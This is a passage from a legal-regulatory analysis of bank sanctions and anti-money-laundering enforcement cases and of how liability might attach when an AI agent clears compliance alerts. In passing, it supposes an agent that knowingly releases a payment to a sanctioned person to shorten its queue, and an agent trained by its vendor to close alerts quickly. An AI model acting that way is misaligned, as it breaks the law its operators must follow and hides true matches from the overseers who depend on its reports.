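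The costliest failure was in the routing of international payments. When two banks have no direct relationship, payments between them pass through intermediaries called correspondent banks. In May 2021, Bank of America began using a system that selected these intermediaries automatically from an outside vendor's directory. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, OFAC sanctioned some of the banks in that directory, but the system kept selecting them.

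Bank of America screened each payment after the system had chosen the route, which should have caught the problem. But some payments went through before the bank had added the newly sanctioned intermediaries to its filter. Others triggered alerts that analysts wrongly cleared. Still others passed because of an "alert suppression rule", which automatically releases a payment if its alert exactly matches one that an analyst has already dismissed as false. The rule saves analysts from reviewing the same alert repeatedly, but if an analyst wrongly dismisses an alert, the software also releases every later payment with a matching one.

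In all, 403 payments worth $14.3 million went to or through 35 sanctioned banks between February 2022 and March 2025. They made up about 97% of the value in the case. The bank had known since March 2022 that its directory contained sanctioned banks, and it removed them with an automated fix in January 2023. Some payments came after the fix, possibly because employees and customers could also name the intermediaries themselves.

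In the second failure, the customer screening system matched customers to the sanctions list correctly but ranked the alerts as low or medium priority, even when the name and date of birth both matched exactly. Analysts therefore reached these alerts late, and three sanctioned people made 31 transactions worth $56,258 in the meantime. Bank of America corrected the ranking in February 2024, six months after someone first identified the problem.

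Out-of-date lists caused the third. In May and June 2023, a human error at a vendor left recent changes out of the bank's watchlist file for about five weeks, and the bank processed six payments worth $100,828 for sanctioned entities. Bank of America found the error in July, about a month after another US bank had blocked one of the payments further along the payment chain. In February 2025, a fault in the bank's own systems kept the previous day's additions out of the file. A ship management company that OFAC had just listed made 26 transactions worth $146,543 in one day.

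The fourth concerned business accounts that employees mishandled. An analyst wrongly dismissed an alert about a newly sanctioned man, so the account of a business he owned stayed open. Four months later the bank moved to a new screening platform and screened all its customers again, which produced more alerts than its staff could handle. Nobody reviewed the new alert about this account until about July 2024, 14 months after the man was sanctioned. By then the business had made six transactions totaling $340. In a separate case, employees let a customer move $189,869 out of restricted accounts, but sanctions staff stopped the money before the customer could use it.

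OFAC did not call any of the violations egregious, but the bank had voluntarily disclosed only 62 of the 475, so OFAC used the schedule for the other 413. The bank also received no reduction for cooperation or repairs. It knew about the routing problem in March 2022 and told OFAC more than once that it was investigating, yet it ran only one narrow lookback. It discovered the full extent of the problem only after OFAC subpoenaed it in January 2025, and many of its answers were late or incomplete.

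Bank of America paid about 79 cents for each dollar of forbidden transactions, compared with TradeStation's 25 cents. If the bank had voluntarily disclosed everything, its base penalty would have been at most half of $14.8 million, or about $7.4 million, so the lack of disclosure added at least $4.2 million. Reductions like TradeStation's would have brought the total below $4 million, so although the misses made the bank liable, most of what it paid was for what it did after it learned of them.

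The vendors that supplied the directory and the faulty watchlist file do not appear among the parties that paid OFAC, so Bank of America would itself have to recover any share of the payment from them.

### Trivial spelling differences and slow repairs

The appendix to OFAC's 2019 framework lists faults in screening software among the common root causes of sanctions violations. Abrigo's *Does Your Compliance Program Fit Within the OFAC Framework for Sanctions Compliance*, a summary by a software vendor, says that some firms did not load updates to the sanctions list, some left out identifiers such as SWIFT codes (which identify banks in payment messages), and some had software that could not recognise alternative spellings such as "Habana" for Havana or "Kuba" for Cuba. The law firm Akin Gump (2019) therefore advised firms to update the software periodically, make sure it screens the relevant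 data and use "fuzzy" matching. A bank that makes one of these mistakes today will have trouble arguing that the mistake was unforeseeable.

Apple's case shows that a matching failure can have a trivial cause. In February 2015 OFAC put SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian software company that sold apps through Apple's App Store, on its sanctions list for drug trafficking. Apple checked its developers against the new list the same day and found no match. It later told OFAC that its software had failed to match "SIS DOO", the name in its own records, with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. The abbreviation "d.o.o." is the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd". Converting both names to lower case and removing the full stops would have made them identical.

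Apple's address for SIS also matched the one on OFAC's list. OFAC had listed SIS's owner, Savo Stjepanovic, by name on the same day as the company, but his name was in an "account administrator" field that Apple did not review, according to the legal site LexBlog. A modern language model would almost certainly match "SIS DOO" to "SIS d.o.o.", but it could not have found Stjepanovic unless someone had given it the field containing his name.

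Apple improved its screening tool in February 2017 but kept doing business with SIS until May 9 of that year, according to the logistics news site FreightWaves. The company paid $466,912. LexBlog attributes the violations to both the software and Apple's failure to take "timely and complete" corrective action, so OFAC seems to have faulted Apple for the slow correction as well as the original error.

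JD Supra's *Report on Supply Chain Compliance* (2020) compares Apple's case with an earlier one, in which Cobham Holdings also screened its customer, found no match and went ahead with the sale. OFAC penalised Cobham in November 2018.

An older case against Bank of America is the clearest evidence of how much slow repair can cost. One of the bank's screening tools could not properly match people with multiple or multi-part surnames, which are common in Spanish. Between 2005 and 2009 the bank processed 208 transactions for people on the sanctions list, mostly in connection with drug trafficking, and failed to block five of their accounts in time. The transactions totaled about $91,192, and the bank paid $16,562,700, about 180 times as much.

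OFAC's *Enforcement Information for July 24, 2014* (2014) reports that at least one official in the bank's sanctions compliance office knew about the defect by October 2006, but the bank did not correct it until February 2009. OFAC classed the 79 transactions from October 6, 2006 onwards as egregious and the earlier ones as non-egregious. It had no information that anyone at the bank knew about the defect before that date. The bank, the tool and the defect were the same throughout, so the classification must have changed mainly because the bank knew about the defect and failed to act.

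The 2014 figures are extreme for two reasons. Nearly all of the $83.65 million base penalty came from 116 transactions under a statute against foreign drug kingpins, whose maximum penalty (now $1,876,699 per violation) is much higher than that of most sanctions laws. OFAC also reduced the total by about four-fifths because the bank had cooperated, rescreened its customers, repaired the tool and agreed to settle. Even after that reduction, a defect that let through less than $100,000 cost more than the routing failures of 2022 to 2025, which let through more than $14 million.

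Britain has also had strict civil liability for sanctions breaches since June 2022. Bank of Scotland was the British bank in the previous section that missed a sanctioned customer because of the spelling on a passport. Like Apple, it already held the information it needed. The UK sanctions office penalised the bank although its software and its reviewer had each made an ordinary mistake, and neither mistake alone would have kept the account open.

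### How these rules would apply to an AI agent

None of these cases involved an AI agent, but OFAC's method doesn't depend on the kind of software. The nearest precedent is probably Bank of America's alert suppression rule, which released payments without any employee seeing the alerts. OFAC attributed those payments to the bank, just as it did the ones analysts had cleared by hand. A bank that used an agent for the same job should expect the same treatment.

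Suppose the agent lets through all 20 of Volkonin's $2,000 instalments. The base penalty for this mistake depends on who reports it first and whether the bank knowingly let it continue. If the bank finds the error itself and discloses all 20 payments, the base penalty is $20,000. If another bank blocks the last instalment and reports it first, it is $200,000. Now suppose a compliance manager learns after the fifth instalment that the agent misreads this kind of name and leaves it running. If OFAC treats the remaining 15 as egregious, as it did with Bank of America in 2014, the base penalty without disclosure is 5 × $10,000 plus 15 × $377,700, or about $5.7 million.

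A bank may also get less credit for disclosing an agent's mistakes. In 2014 Bank of America identified most of the violations itself, but OFAC gave it no credit for voluntary disclosure because they were substantially similar to others OFAC already knew about. An agent's misses tend to share a cause, so they are arguably substantially similar too, and once OFAC learns of one, the bank may have lost the discount for disclosing the rest. In the 2026 settlement, OFAC accepted some of the bank's disclosures as voluntary but rejected most of them, which suggests that unrelated failures can still count separately. The bank therefore needs to find out quickly why the agent made a mistake and search for others with the same cause.

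A bank gains little protection by not looking for such patterns. OFAC asks what a firm would have known "with the exercise of reasonable due diligence", and the first thing it counted against TradeStation was the company's lack of testing. But a test helps the bank only if somebody acts on the result. If a vendor's report shows that the agent often misses names in Devanagari, and the bank has many customers from India, OFAC could later use the report as evidence that the managers had reason to know.

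How much a bank delegates also matters when OFAC assesses the bank's awareness of a violation. Under the Guidelines, OFAC considers whether a firm designed a business process to keep itself from knowing about violations, or had legitimate reasons for a process that made such knowledge "difficult or impossible". A bank that lets an agent close alerts no employee has read fits the second description if it adopted the agent to handle more payments accurately. Its case would be weaker if it had removed its reviewers mainly to save money and had never measured what the agent missed.

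TradeStation's mistakes would be easy to repeat with an agent. Its login tool failed when the company changed the software around it, and an agent can fail in the same way if a new payment system stops sending it the customer's date of birth. The provider may also change the model without telling the bank, so the bank wouldn't know to test it again. The bank can check for both problems by regularly putting made-up payments to sanctioned people through the live system and confirming that the agent escalates them. These payments have to enter where real ones do, or they may never reach the agent, just as TradeStation's test connections never reached the controls they were supposed to test. Staff also need to notice when the agent escalates fewer alerts than usual. The drop could mean that it has become better at dismissing false matches or that it has stopped recognising true ones.

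## When is a broken control an offence in itself?

Suppose the bank's agent stops recognising true matches in March and a technician discovers the fault in June. If no sanctioned person used the bank in those three months, the bank owes OFAC nothing, because it made no forbidden payment. Money-laundering law, however, requires a bank to have adequate controls, so three months without them can be a breach even if every customer was honest. This kind of breach is called a programme failure.

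A bank with sound controls can handle a drug dealer's money without breaking the programme rules, because those rules don't require it to catch every criminal. The bank's care in choosing and testing an AI agent can therefore determine whether it is liable at all, whereas under sanctions law that care affects only how the authorities respond to a violation.

Regulators can punish a broken control without proving that money was laundered, probably because laundering is hard to prove and investigators often depend on banks' own reports to find a case. If regulators needed that proof, the banks with the worst monitoring would be the hardest to punish. The drawback is that regulators can also punish procedural faults that did little harm.

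### What a US programme must contain

The main US statute is the Bank Secrecy Act. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), issued against Bank of America in October, lists the parts of the programme that the Act and its regulations require. A bank needs independent testing, staff training, a person responsible for day-to-day compliance, and internal policies, procedures and controls. It also needs customer due diligence procedures, for learning why each customer uses the bank and watching for transactions that don't fit.

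An AI agent that clears alerts is one of the controls, but the other parts of the compliance programme apply to it too. Someone independent has to test it, and the compliance officer has to know how well it works. It also depends on the bank's due diligence on its customers. If the bank never asked what a customer's business does, the agent can't tell whether a $90,000 transfer from abroad is normal for that business.

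Banks must also report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, generally within 30 days of first detecting the facts that may justify a report. The duty covers transactions that a bank "has reason to suspect", so if an agent wrongly closes an alert, the bank can commit a second breach by filing the report late or not at all.

FinCEN punishes wilful violations, but in civil cases "wilful" includes reckless disregard and wilful blindness. FinCEN doesn't have to show that anyone knew the bank was breaking the law or had a bad motive. A bank that tested its agent sensibly and still missed a launderer has a reasonable defence, but one that never measured what the agent missed could have trouble showing that it wasn't reckless.

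### Metro Bank's missing transactions

In Britain, one of the FCA's general principles requires a firm to take reasonable care to organise and control its affairs, with adequate risk management systems. The FCA fined Metro Bank under this principle for a fault in the data its monitoring software received.

Metro introduced the software in June 2016. To monitor a payment, the software needed a record of the customer, the account and the transaction. A coding error left the account record out of the data feed whenever a customer opened an account and used it on the same day. The software then rejected that transaction and every later one until the account record changed. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Metro, the error affected about 166,000 accounts and 46.5 million transactions over three years. Because of this error and other data problems, Metro failed to monitor more than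 60 million transactions worth over £51 billion, about 6% of its transactions by number.

The law firm Hickman & Rose points out in its commentary on *Metro Bank* that criminals are at least as likely as other customers to open an account and use it the same day. If so, the error removed some of the riskiest accounts from monitoring.

The software put rejected accounts and transactions in folders that Metro's staff called "Bad Data", but nobody regularly reviewed them. The folders also held internal transfers that needed no monitoring, which hid how many customer payments were among them. Junior employees tried to raise the problem with senior staff in 2017 and 2018. In January 2018, the financial crime oversight committee agreed to review it, but removed the decision from the final minutes, intending to return to the issue when it was better understood. The committee didn't discuss it again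 until April 2019, when a test of an upgrade to another system exposed the coding error.

Metro told the FCA the next month and corrected the error in July 2019, but it didn't introduce a regular check that all the data arrived until December 2020. Each day, the system compared the number of records sent with the number received plus the number rejected, and emailed the financial crime staff if the two didn't match.

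The penalty was £16,675,200, after a 30% discount for settling. The FCA didn't have to prove that anyone had laundered money through the unmonitored accounts. Metro's own review of the old transactions, finished in 2022, led to 153 new reports of suspicious activity. Metro had already filed 1,403 reports on customers covered by the review, so other checks had caught a good deal, but about a tenth of the reports came years late.

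### Starling's partial sanctions list

Starling, another young British bank, had a simpler fault that lasted longer. In January 2023 it learned that its automated system had been screening customers against only a fraction of the sanctions list since 2017. The FCA found that the bank grew from about 43,000 customers to 3.6 million over roughly the same period, so this one set-up mistake came to affect more than 80 times as many people.

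The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Starling imposed a penalty of £28,959,426, also after a settlement discount. The screening fault explains only part of the penalty. After the FCA criticised its controls in 2021, Starling agreed to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers, but it then opened over 54,000 such accounts. Starling Bank (2024) accepted the findings in full.

In *Expert view*, the lawyers Vishnyakov and Davies (2024) call the case significant because the FCA could fine Starling for inadequate sanctions systems without showing that it had breached sanctions. According to *Recent FCA financial crime enforcement actions*, by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, a review of old payments did find potential breaches, which were reported to the relevant authorities. A British bank can therefore face two penalties for the same fault, one from the FCA for the inadequate system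 and another from the sanctions office for any prohibited payment that the system let through.

Metro's junior staff had seen signs of trouble. Starling seems to have had no such warning about the list, but the FCA still held it responsible. Testing the control with a few made-up customers, with names from different parts of the list, would probably have revealed the gap in 2017.

### Bank of America and the cost of known faults

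Bank of America's October 2026 penalties were much larger, and its managers had far more warning. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, found that the bank's monitoring system had not properly monitored trillions of dollars in transactions. The bank had known for years that it wasn't passing potentially suspicious activity to investigators, according to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), a news report based on the OCC's announcement. The compliance officer and staff lacked the necessary skills, and internal audit missed long-standing problems that examiners later found.

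FinCEN's order covers conduct from January 2018 to July 2025. The bank was late in reporting more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions, over $1 billion of which involved priority risks such as Chinese money-laundering networks. It admitted wilfully violating the Bank Secrecy Act. Akiva's *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties* reports that Treasury investigators also found that the bank relied heavily on police inquiries and warnings from other banks to identify suspicious activity. The bank responded that it had invested billions in compliance and was "far along" in fixing the problems.

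FinCEN imposed a penalty of $1.2 billion on Bank of America, and the OCC imposed one of $750 million. FinCEN credited the OCC's penalty against its own, which leaves $450 million for FinCEN, according to MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*. *Bank of America Hit With Over $1.96 Billion* (2026) counts the $750 million twice because it adds both penalties in full to the OFAC settlement. Even with the credit, the bank paid about a hundred times as much for its inadequate programme as it paid OFAC for forbidden payments.

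The bank's position was worse because the OCC had already ordered it, in December 2024, to correct faults in several areas, including "transaction monitoring and models". More than a year later, the bank had completed few of the significant steps.

UBS Financial Services, a US brokerage, also failed to act on an order. In 2018 FinCEN found gaps in its automated monitoring. The company didn't close them, and more than 50,000 foreign currency wires worth over $10 billion went unmonitored, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. In August 2026 FinCEN fined the company $125 million, the largest penalty it has imposed on a broker-dealer under the Act, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS* (2026).

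At Merrill Lynch, Bank of America's brokerage arm, the software worked as its operators intended. It gave groups of alerts a risk score, and staff didn't investigate groups that scored below a threshold. Merrill's own analyses showed that this missed suspicious activity, but Merrill didn't lower the threshold until December 2023. It then reviewed the old cases and filed numerous reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Merrill $7.5 million in June 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*. Any bank that lets an AI agent close every alert below a set risk score is running the same kind of control, and has the same duty to act when its own tests show that the threshold is too high.

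### Community Federal's automatic closures

The closest precedent for an alert-clearing agent involves a much smaller bank, Community Federal Savings Bank in New York, which processes payments for financial technology companies. Its payment business had grown quickly since 2020, and it used one automated system to raise alerts and another to sort them. In its *Consent Order* of April 24, 2026, the OCC found that faults in the second system's "logic, data, and methodology" caused it to close alerts that it should have escalated. The system closed "a very high percentage" of the alerts it received.

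A high closure rate isn't necessarily a fault. Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts a month and 95% of them are false. If its system closes 97%, it closes 9,700 alerts when only 9,500 are false, so it must have wrongly closed at least 200. But if 98.7% are false, as at TikTok Pay, all of those closures could be correct. To tell the difference, the bank has to know what share of its alerts is false, which requires people to investigate a random sample that includes alerts the system has closed.

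The OCC found other weaknesses at Community Federal. The first system's thresholds didn't suit the payment business, so some suspicious transactions may never have raised an alert. The bank didn't understand what some of its customers did. Its internal auditor left high-risk areas out of the audit and missed the programme's weaknesses, so the third line of defence didn't make up for the failures in the other two.

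The OCC imposed no fine, and the bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. The bank must hire outside consultants to assess the whole programme and look for suspicious activity it never reported. It must also employ enough skilled staff, and its board must review the monitoring at least once a year. A spokesperson said the repairs were "well underway", according to American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*.

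The order doesn't forbid the bank from closing alerts automatically. *Community Banks Order Signals Fintech Partnership Scrutiny* (2026), by the law firm Bradley, says the wrongly closed alerts "warranted human review", but the OCC wrote only of "further review". The OCC's wording leaves open whether a second AI system could do the review. A cautious bank would follow Bradley's reading and use human reviewers, because copies of a model often repeat each other's mistakes.

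### What these cases can predict about AI agents

None of these cases appears to have depended on a decision by a generative model or an AI agent. A regulator somewhere may still have brought such a case, and the first one may be hard to recognise. The OCC didn't disclose what kind of software sorted Community Federal's alerts, and its findings would read the same whether the software used fixed rules or a machine-learning model.

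The older cases are still good evidence of who will be held responsible when an agent fails. Regulators acted against the firms that ran the systems, whatever the technical cause, and treated missing data, unsuitable thresholds and poor testing as management failures. An agent needs complete data and suitable settings as much as any other software, so a bank that neglects them should expect similar findings. The cases also suggest that a bank will be penalised more heavily for leaving a known fault in place than for having had the fault, as happened under OFAC.

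The Metro and Starling cases are a weaker guide to what counts as adequate testing. Metro could find its missing transactions by counting records, and Starling could compare its list with the government's. Both checks have a clear right answer. If an agent receives every record but misjudges one, counting records won't reveal the mistake. Finding it takes a second judgement about the case, and experts may disagree about money-laundering alerts.

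No regulator in these cases had to decide how much a bank should have foreseen, either. Metro could have known from the start that its software was rejecting records, because the rejected records were in a folder. An AI agent might work well for a year and then fail on a new kind of document, or after its provider changes the model. A regulator would have to judge whether the bank's tests were frequent and varied enough, and the older cases set no numerical standard for this.

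### Should regulators go easy on banks that try AI?

On April 7, 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule that would make it harder to punish some programme failures and would give banks credit for using AI. Comments were due by June 9. The other bank regulators issued a matching proposal in April, and the Federal Reserve published its own in July. In late October, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described FinCEN's rule as proposed.

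FinCEN's proposed rule would keep the basic parts of a programme the same, according to the law firm Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). The main change is that it distinguishes between establishing a programme and implementing it. If a bank has properly established a programme, regulators could not bring an enforcement action based solely on the programme rule unless the bank had failed to implement the programme "in all material respects" (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). Other regulators would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice of enforcement actions (Pillsbury, 2026).

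When deciding on enforcement, FinCEN's director would consider whether the bank uses innovative tools, including AI, that show its programme is effective. *FinCEN's AI signal is reshaping AML compliance now*, from the trade publication RegTech Analyst, concludes that keeping manual processes because they are familiar may become the weaker choice, but acknowledges that FinCEN isn't endorsing every AI product.

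A real argument for leniency is that a better tool tends to reveal what the old one missed, which can expose the bank to punishment for the past. When Merrill lowered its threshold, it found suspicious activity that it should have reported earlier. The SEC took Merrill's repairs into account but still fined it. Merrill had been slow to act, but a compliance officer elsewhere might conclude that it is safer not to look. Because analysts' misses rarely come to light, keeping analysts may also seem safer for a bank than adopting a more accurate agent. This caution would harm the public, since a better tool can catch more criminals, as OCBC's did.

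But the promise of leniency may lead banks to replace staff carelessly. Cutting analysts saves money at once, while the misses may stay hidden for years, as they did at Metro and Starling. Community Federal had both weak staffing and a system that closed too many alerts, and Treasury accused Bank of America of putting revenue ahead of compliance resources. A bank that also expects credit for using AI has even less reason to pay people to check the AI's work.

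The phrase "in all material respects" could add to the danger. An agent might handle most customers well but miss nearly every case of one kind of laundering. The bank could then argue that its programme worked in most respects, even though anyone using that method could get past it. The proposed protection covers only actions based solely on the programme rule, so regulators could still punish the bank for failing to report suspicious transactions, and OFAC could penalise it for forbidden payments. But those breaches usually come to light only after the agent has missed something, whereas a programme case can begin before anyone has exploited the fault.

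Examiners may also give fewer early warnings. In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another US bank regulator, adopted new standards for criticising banks. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the standards direct examiners toward material financial risks and away from process and documentation. *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that this leaves banks with more of the responsibility for managing risk. Examiners could see a missing check like Metro's as only a process fault until someone discovers what it let through.

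The case for leniency is strongest while a bank runs an AI agent alongside its analysts and compares their decisions. If the agent misses something, the analysts can still catch it, and punishing the bank for the agent's mistake would discourage a useful experiment. The case is much weaker once the agent has replaced the analysts, especially if the bank never compared their decisions. FinCEN's proposal would reward banks for using tools that demonstrate effectiveness, so much depends on whether FinCEN asks banks to measure what their agents miss.

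## Can a company be at fault for what only its AI knew?

Suppose the $40,000 payment to Andrei Volkonin came with an invoice that gave his old address, which is the one on the sanctions list. The agent opened the invoice and wrote in its notes that the payee used to live at that address, but closed the alert because he now lives somewhere else. No employee read the invoice or the notes. This mistake is realistic, since a model in Huyut's test often described a match correctly and then cleared it.

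OFAC can fine the bank regardless of what anyone knew, but knowledge affects the size of the fine, the duty to report the payment and the risk of a criminal conviction. The bank therefore faces much more serious consequences if what the agent read in the invoice counts as the bank's own knowledge.

"Knew" is a loose word for what a language model does with an invoice. A court has to decide whether to treat the bank as if it knew, which doesn't require deciding whether the model has a mind.

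### How a company comes to know something

Courts usually attribute to a company what its people know. Under the doctrine of respondeat superior, US federal courts hold a company guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. English courts traditionally considered only the acts and knowledge of the few people who direct the company, but a 2023 statute extended companies' liability to economic crimes by senior managers acting within their authority.

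US courts have sometimes treated a company as knowing everything its employees knew between them. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules and other employees knew the other parts, the bank knew them all. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge when they divide up work.

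Even under this generous rule, a court can combine only what people know. It could do so if three analysts had each read part of the Volkonin file. Here the agent read the whole file and no employee read any of it, so the court has no employee knowledge of the file to combine. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis warned that companies will become increasingly immune to liability as they transfer responsibility from employees to algorithms. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch* describes his account of this problem.

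### Treating the agent as an employee

Diamantis's solution in that article draws on the "extended mind" thesis in philosophy, the idea that a person's mind can include a notebook or other aid if the person relies on it as others rely on memory. Diamantis argued that courts should sometimes treat a company as knowing the information on its servers and intending the decisions of its automated systems.

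The word "sometimes" matters because a bank stores millions of documents that play no part in any decision. Apple stored the name of a sanctioned company's owner in a field that its screening did not check, and it would be odd to say that Apple had the name in mind. The agent opened the Volkonin invoice and used it to decide the case, which is much more like remembering.

A company also has to act before it can be liable for most things, and in law only people act. In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis (2021) looked to corporate law for a way around this. Diamantis then proposed a simpler test in *Employed Algorithms*. If a company has substantial control over an algorithm and benefits substantially from it, the company should be liable for the harm the algorithm causes as if the algorithm were a human employee.

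The bank clearly benefits from an agent that does its analysts' work, but how far the bank controls the agent is less clear. The bank writes the instructions, decides which alerts the agent may close and can switch the agent off. But it can't retrain the underlying model, and the developer may change that model without telling the bank. The bank and the vendor could each argue that the other is the employer. Courts face a similar problem when an agency supplies temporary workers. They usually ask who directs the work, and here that would probably be the bank.

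If the agent counts as an employee, the bank's position depends on what kind of employee the agent resembles. A human analyst who noticed the old address and still thought the payee was someone else would have been careless. The analyst would not have known that Volkonin was under sanctions, only facts that should have led to that conclusion. Attributing those facts to the bank could mean that it had reason to suspect the payment and should have reported it, but wouldn't prove a wilful crime. To prove one on this theory, a prosecutor would need something like a note showing that the agent identified the payee as the man on the list and released the payment anyway to shorten the queue.

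An advantage of the employee model is that judges and juries already know how to apply it. Its main drawback is that a bank could be guilty even if it chose and tested the agent as well as anyone could. But a bank that hires carefully can also be guilty because of one dishonest analyst, so this is an objection to respondeat superior in general. *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) sets criteria for any such rule, including good outcomes, a realistic chance of adoption and support for explainable software, and finds that most of the available models fail them.

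### Judging the bank by what a reasonable bank would do

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) starts from the premise that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do. If liability depended on intention, a company might be immune when it used a program. The paper therefore proposes that courts use either of two familiar techniques. They can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or they can ignore intentions and ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably.

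Ayres and Balkin base their argument for the second technique on why the law normally considers a person's state of mind. People who could be punished for innocent mistakes would avoid speaking or acting even when they had every right to. A program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence, so they see no reason to extend this protection to it. They also think that replacing a human agent with an AI should not, in general, lower anyone's duty of care.

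In the Volkonin case, the court would ask how the bank chose, tested and supervised the agent. The bank would probably be at fault if it had never checked how the agent handled old addresses, but probably not if it had tested such cases thoroughly and found no problem.

This is sensible for a mistake, but it could violate Ayres and Balkin's own principle about replacing people. If a human analyst knowingly released the payment for the bank's benefit, even a careful bank could be guilty. Under the reasonableness test, a careful bank would not be guilty if an AI agent did the same thing, so it would be better off using the AI. The presumption of intention would remove this advantage, but it would also convict the careful bank. Ayres and Balkin would use the presumption "where necessary", so a court would have to decide when it is necessary.

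The argument that a program has no liberty to lose is stronger for civil penalties than for crimes, because the company could lose its licence and its managers could go to prison. If a court convicted them of a crime that requires knowledge when they had only acted unreasonably, it would lower the standard for people as well as for software.

### Looking to the programmer's knowledge

The best-known court decision on whose knowledge counts when software acts alone is a contract case. In 2017 a fault cut off outside price data to Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. Its platform then automatically used some customers' Bitcoin to buy Ether, another cryptocurrency, at about 250 times the market price. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose software offered this price whenever it lacked market data. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. It argued that they rested on a mistake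 B2C2 knew about, although no person at either company had seen the trades happen.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered what B2C2's programmer knew. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, Quoine needed to show that the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and that he had acted to take advantage of the mistake. Quoine lost, and Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that four judges formed the majority.

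This test works poorly for the Volkonin invoice. The "programmer" could be the bank employee who wrote the agent's instructions, an engineer at the vendor or a researcher at the model's developer, and none of them saw the invoice. The case also concerned deterministic algorithms, which always produce the same output from the same input. B2C2's programmer had chosen the extreme price, so it made sense to ask why, but nobody chose the agent's inference that a new address meant a different man.

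But another part of the ruling applies to agents more easily. The majority counted everything the programmer learned until the contract was made, not only what the programmer knew while writing the software. *Algorithmic contracts*, a commentary in the Singapore Law Review, explains that the doctrine also covers someone who later discovers the other side's likely mistake and leaves the algorithm running to exploit it. By analogy, a bank would be treated as knowing about its agent's mistake if a manager learned of it and left the agent running. OFAC reasoned in much the same way about Bank of America's surname defect.

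The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked whether a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have found it obvious that something had gone fundamentally wrong. This test suits AI agents better because it applies whether or not anybody looked. A reasonable person who compared Volkonin's invoice with the sanctions list would have noticed the address, so the bank would gain nothing from leaving the file to an agent. However, Mance was deciding whether to undo a trade, which would only have put both companies back where they started, and it is much more serious to punish a bank for what a reasonable person would have seen.

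All of these approaches would count against a bank whose manager had been warned about the agent. The employee model and Mance's test would also hold the invoice against the careful bank, while the majority's test in *Quoine* and the reasonableness standard generally would not.

### Can agency law fill the gap?

US agency law has a rule that seems to fit this problem. If an agent knows or has reason to know a fact that is material to its duties, the law attributes that fact to the principal, the person or company the agent acts for. The old address was material to the agent's only duty, so the bank would have notice of it.

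Legal agency requires two persons who both consent to it, and an AI agent isn't a person and can't consent. Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), therefore uses agency law and economics mainly to diagnose what can go wrong. The agent has information the principal lacks and discretion the principal can't fully define in advance, and it may not serve the principal loyally. The bank has all three problems. It hasn't seen the invoice, it can't write a rule for every doubtful match, and its vendor may have trained the agent to close alerts quickly.

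Kolt argues that the usual remedies may not work well on AI agents. An employer can pay an analyst for accuracy, watch the analyst work and dismiss one who cheats. An AI agent has no salary to lose, and if people checked every closure, the bank would save little by using it. Agency theory therefore explains why the bank needs new controls, but it does not settle what the bank knows.

Recent scholarship has mostly tried to attribute an AI's conduct to people or companies without making the AI a legal person. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when to treat AI-generated conduct as intentional for a particular legal doctrine. The law firm Jones Walker explains that the paper separates legal status from attribution, which is how the law assigns intent and responsibility. A court taking this approach could treat the agent's notes as the bank's knowledge for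 the duty to report suspicious payments but not for a sanctions crime. That seems fairer than a single answer for every purpose, though a bank would find the outcome harder to predict.

Shruti Rajagopalan also thinks personhood is a distraction, but for a historical reason. In her abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she points out that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations and Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. AI agents may act with no identifiable human in that position. This is a serious concern when someone releases an agent anonymously on the internet, but a smaller one for a bank, which has a licence, an address and named officers.

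*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey the law, which is meant to prevent the breach. Such an agent would refuse an instruction to release payments to people it had identified as under sanctions. But if it misjudged the invoice, it might still close the alert, because it would have no reason to think that doing so was illegal.

### The responsibility gap

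In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described the worry behind many of these proposals. People are normally held responsible for a machine because they can control it or at least predict what it will do. Matthias argued that the maker and operator of a learning machine can't predict its behaviour, so it is unjust to hold them responsible for everything it does. He concluded that society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible for some of the harm.

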